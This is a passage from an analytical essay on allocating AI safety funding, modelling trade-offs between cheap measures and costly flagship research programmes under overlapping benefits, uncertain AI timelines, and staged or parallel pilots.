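A rich foundation has already funded the best cheap measures, so it gives up less by moving $80 million out of them. It can reasonably back a programme that is unlikely to succeed and that a smaller foundation should refuse, even if the two agree on every fact. Other people's spending has the same effect. If AI companies and other donors already put $100 million into these cheap measures, a funder with $100 million of its own should use the 2.5% threshold.

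These thresholds are only as reliable as the cheap-measures formula. If cheap measures were twice as effective at every level of spending, the break-even chance for a $100 million budget would double to 14.4%, uncomfortably close to the 20% estimate. The thresholds also don't account for whether the flagship would finish before the deadline, or whether a pilot could improve the estimate first.

### When the benefits overlap

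Adding the two benefits together, as in the packages above, often overstates their combined value, because both efforts protect against some of the same dangers. Economists call such options *substitutes* because having one lowers the value of the other.

Suppose that the total risk is 10 points, that cheap measures remove 30% of it, and that a successful flagship halves whatever is left. Alone, the cheap measures would remove 3 points and the flagship 5. Together they remove 6.5, because the cheap measures leave only 7 points for the flagship to halve. The total is the same if the flagship is counted first, since it removes 5 points and the cheap measures then remove 1.5. If a different charity ran each project, both could in good faith report what their project would remove alone, and a donor who added the reports would get 8 points, overstating the benefit by 1.5.

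The figure of 3.5 assumes that the flagship works equally well against the failures cheap measures catch and the ones they miss. It adds only 2 points if it would have prevented everything the cheap measures prevent, and the full 5 if it prevents only failures they miss. If Resolution's founders are right about the limits of ordinary repairs, their programme overlaps little with those repairs and keeps most of its value however many of them a company makes. A funder therefore needs to ask which failures each project would prevent, as well as how many.

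Overlap makes little difference in the $100 million example. Suppose the total risk is 20 points, so that removing 10 means halving it. The $20 million of cheap measures leaves 19.2 points. A 20% chance of halving the remaining risk is worth 1.92 points instead of 2, so the package removes 2.72 points instead of 2.80. The flagship's break-even chance of success rises from 7.2% to 7.5%. Overlap matters much more to someone who believes that cheap measures remove a third or a half of the risk, but that person also has less need of a flagship.

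### When each effort needs the other

With *complements*, by contrast, having one raises the value of the other. Research and adoption are complements because a safety method protects nobody until a developer uses it or a government requires it.

Suppose that the flagship's 20% is only the chance that the research works, and that developers would adopt a working method with 30% probability. The chance that it reduces any risk is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, which is below the 7.2% threshold. Suppose also that $10 million of adoption work, such as engineering help for developers and draft rules for governments, would raise the 30% to 60%. The funder now has four packages:

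- cheap measures only: 1.52 points
- flagship, with $20 million of cheap measures: 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40 points
- adoption work, with $90 million of cheap measures: 0 + 1.47 = 1.47 points
- flagship and adoption work, with $10 million of cheap measures: 1.20 + 0.55 = 1.75 points

Each of the two proposals makes things worse alone, but together they are the best package. A foundation would reject both if its research team reviewed one and its policy team reviewed the other.

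Some people think the field makes this mistake on a large scale. Michael Dickens reviewed neglected AI safety projects for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The review's summary puts funding for implementation at less than 10% of funding for research. Implementation here means work such as turning safety ideas into legal clauses and persuading officials to adopt them.

The figure has a weak basis. Rethink Priorities, which wrote the summary, attributes it to "quick estimates". In the body of the review, Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into research compared with policy and advocacy, though his sense is that research gets much more. He does cite a LinkedIn count of three governance researchers for every governance advocate, but that measures people, not money, and excludes technical research. If there were also more than seven technical researchers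 per advocate, advocates would number less than a tenth of researchers, so the claim is plausible. But it leaves out the engineers inside AI companies who put new methods into use, and Dickens favours more advocacy, so he is not a neutral judge of the shortage.

Even with an accurate ratio, we would not know how to spend the next dollar. If the benefit were proportional to research spending multiplied by implementation spending, an even split would be best, and a field that spent ten to one would get only a third of the possible benefit (10/11 × 1/11 ≈ 0.08, compared with ½ × ½ = 0.25). But nothing suggests that the two matter equally. Dickens himself thinks a few writers could draft a relatively large number of bills using existing research. If so, a small share of the money may be enough for implementation, though the first few writers would be extremely valuable. A list of methods that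 work but that nobody has adopted, with the reason for each, would be more useful evidence.

### Several catastrophes at once

Governments and large foundations also choose which dangers to address, such as AI or pandemics. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that judging each policy separately can lead to bad choices, even if the estimate for each one is correct.

They measure the benefit of a policy by the largest share of its consumption that society would give up to have it. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a known future date unless someone prevents them, and each halves consumption. With the other catastrophe still on its way, society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent one. Prevention costs 35%. Both policies therefore pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Their welfare scores, where a number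 closer to zero is better, are

- prevent neither: −5
- prevent one: −4.62
- prevent both: −4.73

Preventing only one catastrophe is best. Paying for the first policy leaves people poorer, so giving up another 35% hurts more. Preventing the first catastrophe also makes the future richer, so preventing the second does less good. Society would now give up at most 33% of what it has left to prevent the second, which is less than the 35% it would cost.

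Martin and Pindyck's general result is that benefits add while costs multiply. They convert each policy's benefit and cost into units of welfare, B and K, and choose the set of policies with the highest value of

- (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

In another of their examples, one large catastrophe has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, while each of two smaller ones has a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. The possible sets score as follows:

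| Catastrophes prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One small | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one small | 1.39 |
| Both small | 1.41 |

A government that dealt with the worst threat first and then looked for the next-best addition would stop at 1.39 and miss the best set, which leaves out the policy it began with.

Martin and Pindyck also tried the method on seven real dangers, using very rough figures for likelihood, damage and cost. At moderate aversion to risk, they would prevent all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe, although each of the seven policies passes a cost-benefit test on its own. At high aversion to risk, they would prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) notes that practitioners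 had not taken up the approach, and that a full list of possible disasters might be too hard to compile.

The best split also depends on whether policies can be partly carried out. If governments can reduce each danger by degrees and the cost of doing so rises steadily enough, Martin and Pindyck's condition for the best mix is a version of the equal-value rule, in which every policy has the same ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost. But in one of their examples with two catastrophes, if partial prevention is possible, the best plan is to prevent the first completely and reduce the second by 37%. If each policy is all or nothing, the best plan is to prevent the second and ignore the first.

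Martin and Pindyck accept that the ordinary test works when policies are few and small compared with the economy. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is roughly 0.001% of the world's yearly output, so no AI safety grant will make society noticeably poorer. A treaty that stopped AI development for a decade might do so, and a government considering such a treaty should assess it together with its other large commitments.

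For a foundation, its own budget plays the part of the economy. Take the earlier cheap-measures formula with a budget of $200 million and two separate flagships, each costing $80 million and each with a 4% chance of removing 10 points. If their benefits add, the expected totals are

- no flagship: 1.86 points
- one flagship: 0.40 + 1.61 = 2.01 points
- both flagships: 0.80 + 1.10 = 1.90 points

Funding either flagship or both is better than funding neither, but funding only one is best. Funding the first makes the remaining money more valuable, so the second needs a success rate of 5.1% instead of 2.5% to be worth funding. A foundation that has just made one very large grant should therefore set a higher standard for the next, even if the second proposal is just as good.

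In Martin and Pindyck's basic model, people survive each catastrophe but are poorer afterwards, so preventing one makes preventing another less valuable. The effect reverses when the catastrophes would cause human extinction. Suppose AI and an engineered pandemic each have an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. Removing the AI risk raises the chance of survival from 81% to 90%, a gain of 9 percentage points. If the pandemic risk had already been removed, the gain would be 10 points, from 90% to 100%, so the two policies are mild complements. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) adds deaths to the model and examines how they affect the links between policies.

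Martin and Pindyck offer one shortcut, which is to discard any policy that costs more than it is worth on its own. Their proof assumes that benefits add, so the shortcut is unsafe when policies are worth more together than separately. In the earlier example, it would have discarded both the flagship and the adoption work. A funder with ten large proposals can instead have a computer score all 1,024 combinations, counting overlaps and dependencies, and divide the money left over from each combination among small grants by the equal-value rule. This takes little computing, but someone still has to estimate how each proposal affects the others, and grant applications rarely include those estimates.

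## How does an uncertain deadline change the split?

So far the $80 million flagship has had a 20% chance of removing 10 risk points, however long it took. Suppose instead that it helps only if its team finishes before the deadline, while cheap measures are always ready in time. If q is the chance of finishing in time, a funder with $100 million can choose between

- cheap measures only: 1.52 points
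- the flagship with $20 million of cheap measures: 2.00 × q + 0.80 points

The second package is better when q exceeds (1.52 − 0.80) ÷ 2.00, or about 36%. A funder can therefore reasonably back a programme that will probably finish too late, because the $80 million would otherwise go to the least useful cheap measures.

### The longest lead time worth funding

To turn a forecast into a value for q, the simplest assumption is that the deadline, if it hasn't arrived yet, is always equally likely to arrive in the coming year. If h is the yearly rate, a programme with a lead time of T years finishes first with probability

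- q = exp(−h × T)

Setting q to 36% gives a longest acceptable lead time of about 1.02 ÷ h years.

| Yearly rate h | Median wait for the deadline | Longest acceptable lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 10 years |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |

h is a continuous rate, so a value of 30% means about a 26% chance of arrival within any one year. In every row, the longest acceptable lead time is about one and a half times the median wait.

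A two-year delay can reverse the choice. With h at 20%, a four-year programme has a 45% chance of finishing in time, and its package removes 1.70 points. If the programme takes six years, that chance falls to 30% and the package removes 1.41 points, less than cheap measures alone. NASA's Webb telescope launched about seven years late, so a two-year delay is hardly a pessimistic assumption.

A richer funder can wait longer for a flagship to finish. With a $200 million budget, the flagship needs only a 12% chance of finishing in time, so at a rate of 30% its lead time can be seven years instead of 3.4.

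A programme can also take longer if it produces something useful along the way. At a rate of 30%, a five-year flagship that delivers everything at the end makes the package worth 1.25 points. If half its benefit arrived after two years, the package would be worth 1.58, slightly more than cheap measures alone. Within six months of its announcement, OpenAI's Superalignment team had published a result that others could use, so it is realistic to ask a flagship for early products, unless it is working on a proof that is worth nothing until the last step.

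Cheap measures may also miss the deadline. If they take six months to put in place, the longest acceptable lead time for the flagship programme rises by six months.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts now range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters choose different milestones. The earliest forecasts shifted in November, after METR investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. As Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge for themselves how long the acceleration will last.

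Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest date among them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks arrival in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

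Others also expect rapid progress. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures by Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and expects much faster gains within a year or two. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years.

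At the slow end, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a median AGI forecast of 2050 from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives an intermediate median of 2038 for transformative AI.

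If each date is the median for a deadline with a constant yearly rate, the longest acceptable lead times for the flagship are roughly

| Forecast | Median wait | Longest acceptable lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | about 1 year | 1.5 years |
| Hassabis | 2–3 years | 3–4.5 years |
| Ord | 12 years | 18 years |
| LEAP panel | 24 years | 35 years |

The same programme is therefore far too slow on one respectable forecast and comfortably early on another.

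Recent forecasting errors give some reason to discount the slowest forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it too. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and LEAP's definition of AGI is closer to those effects than to a mathematics test.

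A constant rate is also too simple. In August the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo's group, published Brendan Halstead's estimate that AI has a 60% chance of being able to replace all of a leading company's software engineers by January 2030, and an 80% chance by January 2035. Those figures imply a rate of about 27% a year until 2030 and 14% a year for the next five years. The rate falls because, if AI has not reached the milestone by 2030, progress has probably run into some obstacle. The November forecast supersedes his numbers, but the reasoning still applies. A programme that survives the next few years has a better chance of finishing than the formula implies.

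Forecasts also change faster than funders can adjust a flagship programme. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A funder who used his medians as the deadline would have approved a four-year programme in January and rejected it in April. The group's forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, but Anthropic paused some of its own training in the past year, so the actual dates may well be later.

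### Build the field first, research later

In 2014, experts expected human-level AI much later. The median date in a survey of 174 experts was 2040, and among the leading AI researchers surveyed it was 2050. With 25 to 35 years apparently available, Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that people should spend the next decade mainly building up the field and leave most direct research for later.

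Ord thought it quite plausible that direct research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, partly because of what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may learn that another risk was greater, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

Some work is worth more when people do it early. Correcting a field's direction early prevents more wasted work, and skills and well-run organisations built early are useful for longer. Recruitment can also compound, because new members recruit others. Ord suggested that an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred extra hours of work later. This is possible over 25 years, since a movement that grows by 20% a year grows about 95-fold in that time. Over three years it grows only 1.7-fold, so much of the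 case for recruiting first disappears when the deadline is close.

Ord also considered *serial depth*, meaning work whose stages have to be done in order. This favours starting deep research early, because extra staff can't do the fifth stage before someone has finished the fourth. He was least certain of this point, and the business examples he had found needed only a couple of years' head start. Alignment theory could need a longer one, since nobody knows how many stages it has.

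Ord allowed exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or win academic respect for the subject. The decade he set aside for field-building ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule the emphasis should by now have moved towards direct work. In a postscript, he also accepted a further reason for early research, suggested by Cotton-Barratt. Each extra hour of work counts for more if the deadline comes early, because few people will have worked on the problem by then.

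### Two models from 2015

Cotton-Barratt turned that argument into two models. Both compare an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving "soon" with one aimed at AI arriving "later". By soon he meant within 20 years, or by 2035, and by later he meant in the 50 years after that. He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate four ratios:

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
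| Probability: soon ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work: soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by the deadline: later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far: later ÷ soon | 3 | 1–10 |

His first model covers only what the work achieves directly. The work matters only if the scenario occurs, so he multiplies by its probability. He multiplies by relevance because people can see more clearly what will help against AI that resembles today's. He then divides by all the work that the scenario will ever receive, because with logarithmic returns the next unit is worth less in proportion to the total. That gives

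- 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

in favour of AI arriving soon. The early scenario is less than a quarter as likely, but a unit of work on it counts for ten times as much because so few others will have time to contribute.

In the second model, work today attracts more work later. Effort on both problems grows exponentially, so someone who raises the total so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that extra 1% is equally valuable whenever the deadline falls. A newcomer therefore does most good where the work done so far is smallest relative to the scenario's probability:

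- 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On this model, work aimed at the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable. The model overstates the case for waiting because it assumes that growth never levels off, while the first model leaves out growth. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie in between.

The estimates behind these medians varied widely. Eight people estimated the first ratio and five estimated each of the others. The direct-value model gives 0.12 with the lowest answers and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. He drew only modest lessons, mainly that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, so an excellent opportunity in one could beat a typical opportunity in the other. He also suspected that people avoided work on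 early scenarios because their careers would look wasted if AI came late.

When it is uncertain how crowded the field will become, the value of the next unit of work in the model depends on the average of 1 ÷ total work, not on 1 ÷ the average total. Suppose the later problem will receive either 10 or 1,000 units of work, with equal probability. The average is 505 units, but the next unit is worth as much as if the total were only about 20. A small chance that the field stays neglected therefore adds a lot to the value of preparing for late scenarios.

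These estimates are out of date. A ratio of 0.22 means that, if AI arrived within 70 years, there was an 18% chance of it arriving by 2035. Many forecasters now put that chance at 50% or more. At 50%, with the other medians unchanged, both models favour early scenarios, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. But the other medians are just as old, and nobody appears to have collected new ones.

Cotton-Barratt thought an early deadline might favour making assumptions about what the AI will look like and solving some cases, while a later one would leave time for a comprehensive approach. Repairing current models' training environments takes the first approach, and Resolution is attempting something closer to the second.

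### Which deadline gives the most leverage?

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor make a newer comparison in the note from Forethought that distinguished leverage from probability. They consider three dates by which companies might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They leave aside how likely each date is and compare only the leverage. An effort can help in two ways:

- reducing takeover risk: the fall in the chance that AI seizes control × the value of a future in which it doesn't
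- improving the outcome: the rise in that value × the chance that AI doesn't seize control

For the first kind of work, they find the most leverage when the deadline is two to ten years away. Researchers and officials who already know the subject and can start at once should focus on the shorter deadlines in that range, because few others will be able to help in time and there is more risk to remove. Funders should focus on the longer ones, because money is hard to use well within a year or two. A decade would give new organisations time to form and might let funders pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research under human control.

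The second kind of work includes preventing AI-assisted coups and protecting public debate. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend aiming it at scenarios where the deadline is more than ten years away, because AI is less likely to seize control in those scenarios, and this work achieves nothing if it does.

This gives a foundation and an AI company different reasons to choose long or short programmes, even if they agree about everything else. A company's engineers can act before the end of 2027, while a foundation that wants to spend hundreds of millions of dollars may do better with programmes that mature around 2035. However, Forethought's advice to funders is about money in general, and a single grant can still pay for quick work by people who are ready to start.

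### How much is the future worth in each case?

The comparison also depends on how good the future would be without a takeover. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of passing four tests, and multiplied the results:

| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
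| avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| empowering people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Dividing the 2035 result by the 2027 result gives 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. Taylor and MacAskill conclude that preventing a takeover is worth about 30% to 50% more if the deadline is 2035 than if it is 2027. Lowering takeover risk by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline.

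The adjustment is far too uncertain to justify two decimal places. MacAskill and Taylor name concentration of power as the main danger of a short timeline, but their estimates for that row alone make the 2035 future only 5% to 8% more valuable than the 2027 one. Most of the difference comes from the rows on values and reflection, which concentration of power also affects. Taylor calls her figures for those rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about the last row. Their totals for the same scenario also differ by a factor of four or five.

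Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 given in the note. With the corrected figure, she should value success on the 2035 timeline about 75% more than on the 2045 timeline, not 93% more. The order of the scenarios doesn't change. A larger weakness, which MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge, is that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the 2027 scenario first. A funder who wants only to prevent catastrophe, and doesn't try to value what comes afterwards, has no reason to use the adjustment.

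Valuing risk reduction more when the deadline is late has a fairly small effect on the case for the flagship. If a point of risk reduction is worth 30% more when the deadline is late enough for the flagship to finish, the lowest acceptable chance of finishing in time falls from 36% to 30%. If it is worth 50% more, the threshold falls to 27%. If instead the cheap measures were three times as effective when the deadline came early, the threshold would rise from 36% to 63%. The dispute about how much more people can achieve on short timelines therefore matters more than the dispute about how good the future will be.

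### Planning for several dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single year, because well-informed people have long disagreed and most are individually very uncertain. His example is Kokotajlo's forecast, published before the November revision, of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, with a 10% chance of a date after 2050. Ord's own forecast is wider, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years.

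Forethought recommends that governments, academics and civil society give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for an early deadline. Ord thinks AI safety specialists already do this and may be overdoing it, though he admits he doesn't know everything they are working on.

Ord shows what is lost by neglecting slow projects with the example of a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. With the same 80%, the flagship package is worth 2.40 points, compared with 1.52 for cheap measures alone. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for the deadline, because the best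 option is often several times as good as the second best.

He also expects the world of 2035 to be very different. Other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may demand regulation that is impossible today. A flagship programme planned for a late deadline should therefore not depend on any one of today's companies adopting its results.

One reader agreed that timelines are broad but still thought most people should focus on short ones. He expected work aimed at an early deadline to stay useful if the deadline was late, and work aimed at a late deadline to help less if it was early. For example, if a short project is worth 10 units when AI comes early and 6 when it comes late, and a long project is worth 2 and 12, the short project is better when the chance of early arrival is above 43%. If the short project were worth nothing when AI came late, and the long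 project nothing when it came early, the threshold would be 55%.

The argument works well for monitoring tools and trained researchers, who can turn to other problems later. It is weaker for work that has to grow over many years, because nobody can make up for ten missed years at the last moment. Forethought's examples are outreach to students and support for junior politicians, both worth much less on a 2027 timeline than on a 2035 one.

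Another reader doubted that the AI safety community was hedging well against an early deadline. He thought it spent too much on trying to solve alignment and too little on delaying the deadline. These two efforts can be complements, like research and adoption. If the deadline arrives at a yearly rate of 30%, a five-year flagship has a 22% chance of finishing in time, which is too low to justify it. If an agreement to slow development reduced the rate to 20%, the chance would rise to 37%, just above the threshold.

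### Weighting by decisions

An essay in the newsletter Multiplier (2026) questions the idea of a single deadline. Its author argues that the important decisions about AI will be spread over years, some before and some after any particular technical milestone. He takes Greenblatt's rough estimate of when they will fall and multiplies each period by how much one person's work could achieve in it:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Adjusted share |
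|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

He applies this to a two-year master's degree that starts in January 2027 and makes someone 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Without the degree, the student can influence 60% of the important decisions by the end of 2036. With it, they miss the first 15% but have 1.4 times the effect on the other 45%, which is equivalent to 63%, so the degree is slightly better. But after adjusting for leverage, the figures are 87% without the degree and about 60% with it, so the student should start work at once.

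The leverage figures are weak. The author adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and says they may be completely wrong. The advice about the degree doesn't depend on them much, because the options were so close that any early leverage above 1.2 would favour starting work.

The flagship programme is more sensitive to the leverage adjustment. If it begins in January 2027 and needs to reach at least 36% of the important decisions, its lead time can be a little over ten years under the unadjusted shares, but only about five and a half under the adjusted ones. A six-year programme would therefore pass under the unadjusted shares and fail under the adjusted ones, solely because of an unchecked guess about leverage.

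Delaney lists arguments on both sides, and two of them depend on how dangerous AI is, so two people with the same timelines can prefer opposite strategies. If catastrophe is unlikely, most of the remaining danger may come from AI arriving unusually early, and a funder should concentrate on that case. If catastrophe is very likely, the world may survive mainly in cases where AI arrives late, and a funder could do more good by improving the odds in those cases.

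Delaney finds the case for early dates slightly stronger. He tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. If the yearly chance of arrival stays constant, that date comes after about half the median wait. Someone with a ten-year median would then plan for a deadline about five years away.

He calls this very simplistic, and it would be a poor test of whether to fund a flagship. A programme that finishes at the 30th percentile has a 70% chance of being in time, almost twice the 36% that the example requires. A funder who treated that date as a fixed deadline would reject every slower programme, including many worth funding. Delaney's figure is more useful for deciding how strongly a whole portfolio should favour early finish dates, with some projects finishing well before the 30th percentile and others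 well after it.

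## Should money be committed at once, in stages, or held back?

So far the funder has had to accept or reject the flagship programme on the first day. It could instead pay for a pilot and decide afterwards.

Suppose the flagship's chance of success is only 5%. Funding it outright, along with $20 million of cheap measures, would remove 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30 risk points, less than the 1.52 from spending the whole $100 million on cheap measures. Now suppose that a $5 million pilot would show for certain whether the full programme would work:

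- if it would (5%): the flagship and $15 million of cheap measures remove 10.69 points
- if it wouldn't (95%): $95 million of cheap measures remove 1.50 points
- expected result: 0.05 × 10.69 + 0.95 × 1.50 = 1.96 points

A pilot is therefore well worth funding even for a programme that the funder should otherwise refuse. The funder loses little if the pilot fails, because the last $5 million spent on cheap measures removes only 0.02 points. Even a $20 million pilot, the most expensive that would leave enough money for the flagship, would bring the total to 1.85 points.

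If the chance of success is 20%, the pilot gives 3.34 points, against 2.80 for starting the flagship at once. In four cases out of five, the pilot saves the funder from spending $80 million on a failure. A pilot this cheap and reliable is the best choice for any chance of success between about 0.3% and 86%. Above that range, the funder is so likely to go ahead that the pilot's result isn't worth $5 million.

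### Slow and misleading pilots

A pilot also takes time. Suppose the flagship would certainly finish before the deadline if it started now, and let q be the chance that it still finishes in time after the pilot. At a 20% chance of success, the pilot plan removes 2.00 × q + 1.34 points, which is less than an immediate start removes if q is below about 73%.

The delay caused by a pilot matters less when the flagship may be late anyway. At a yearly deadline rate of 30%, a four-year programme has a 30% chance of finishing in time, and starting it at once removes 1.41 points, which is worse than cheap measures alone. A year-long pilot cuts the chance of finishing in time to 22%, but the plan still removes about 1.62 points, after allowing for the risk that the deadline arrives while $80 million is being held back until the result. Because the flagship is now a poor use of its full budget, the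 funder gains more from being able to cancel it.

Real pilots are sometimes wrong, and the damage depends on how they go wrong:

| | 5% chance of success | 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without a pilot | 1.52 | 2.80 |
| Pilot is always right | 1.96 | 3.34 |
| Pilot is right four times in five | 1.71 | 2.84 |
| Pilot misses half the programmes that would work | 1.73 | 2.69 |
| Pilot passes half the programmes that wouldn't | 1.58 | 3.02 |

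If the flagship has a 20% chance of success, a pilot that is right 80% of the time adds only 0.04 points, so almost any delay would make the pilot a mistake. A pilot that misses half the good programmes is useless in this case, because the flagship still has an 11% chance of success after a bad result. That is above the 8% or so that justifies the remaining cost, so the funder should go ahead whatever the result. If the flagship has only a 5% chance, passing bad programmes does more harm than missing good ones, since most programmes that pass will be bad. If the pilot is right only 60% of the time, a good result raises the 5% chance to just 7%. The funder should then turn the flagship down whatever the result, so the $5 million spent on the pilot is wasted.

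Pilots of alignment research can mislead funders in either direction. A method may work on small models and fail on more capable ones, so a pilot can succeed even when the full programme won't. If a programme depends on having 60 people in one place, as Resolution's founders argue, a trial with six may fail even though the full version would have succeeded. Staging a grant also doesn't necessarily test the research. Resolution's grant is staged because the last third of the money is conditional, but those conditions don't make it a pilot of the research.

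### Several approaches at once

A funder can also run several pilots at once and drop the less successful ones. The economist Richard Nelson studied this approach for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that parallel projects are most clearly justified when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

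His later paper, from 1961, contains a worked example that *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out and criticises. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A bad design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force tests its prototypes and finishes only one, choosing a good design if there is one.

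| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two together | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three together | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four together | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, building three at once is best.

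Scherer objected that Nelson compared only designs that start together, when the Air Force could try one, drop it if it was poor, and then start the next. This plan, shown in the last row, is the cheapest in the table and the slowest. It is the best choice only if finishing a month sooner is worth less than about half a million dollars, so an early deadline favours trying approaches together.

The wartime atomic bomb programme shows how much it can matter to fund several methods at once. American officials began with five ways of producing the bomb's material, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but it proved too difficult, and officials cancelled its production plant in November 1942. A programme that had put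 everything into the centrifuge would have lost a year. Few funders could pay for five full-scale attempts, though. The officials could also tell whether a method had produced the material, while AI safety funders may find success harder to judge.

In the running example, suppose that there are four rival flagships, each with a 5% chance of success, and that the funder can afford only one. It spends $20 million on four reliable pilots and has $80 million left, either for a flagship that passes or for cheap measures. If the four succeed or fail independently,

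- chance that at least one would work: 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%
- expected result: 0.185 × 10 + 0.815 × 1.42 ≈ 3.01 points

That is more than the 2.80 from a single flagship with a 20% chance of success and no pilot. If all four pilots depend on the same theory and fail together, the result drops to 1.85, because the funder has paid to test the same theory four times. Rival pilots therefore need different assumptions as well as different teams.

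Scherer found other reasons to combine sequential and parallel projects. Running projects in sequence is better when the results of one improve the next, while running them in parallel is better when teams can learn from each other as they work. In one of his examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95% chance of at least one success. The cheapest plan over six periods starts 6 projects in the first, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the periods that follow, and stops once one succeeds. Starting small leaves most of the money unspent if an early project works.

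The Alignment Project's 60 grants could serve as the early stage of such a plan, but only if a funder has kept enough money and time to expand the best of them.

### Which option to try first

If a funder has to try options one at a time, it also needs an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize. The searcher knows the odds for each box and what it costs to open, can open as many as she likes, and keeps only the best prize. For each box, she finds the value z at which

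- cost = E[max(payoff − z, 0)]

where E stands for the expected value. If she already held a prize worth z, she would be indifferent between keeping it and paying to open that one box. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest z first, and to stop once the best prize so far is worth more than the z of every box still closed.

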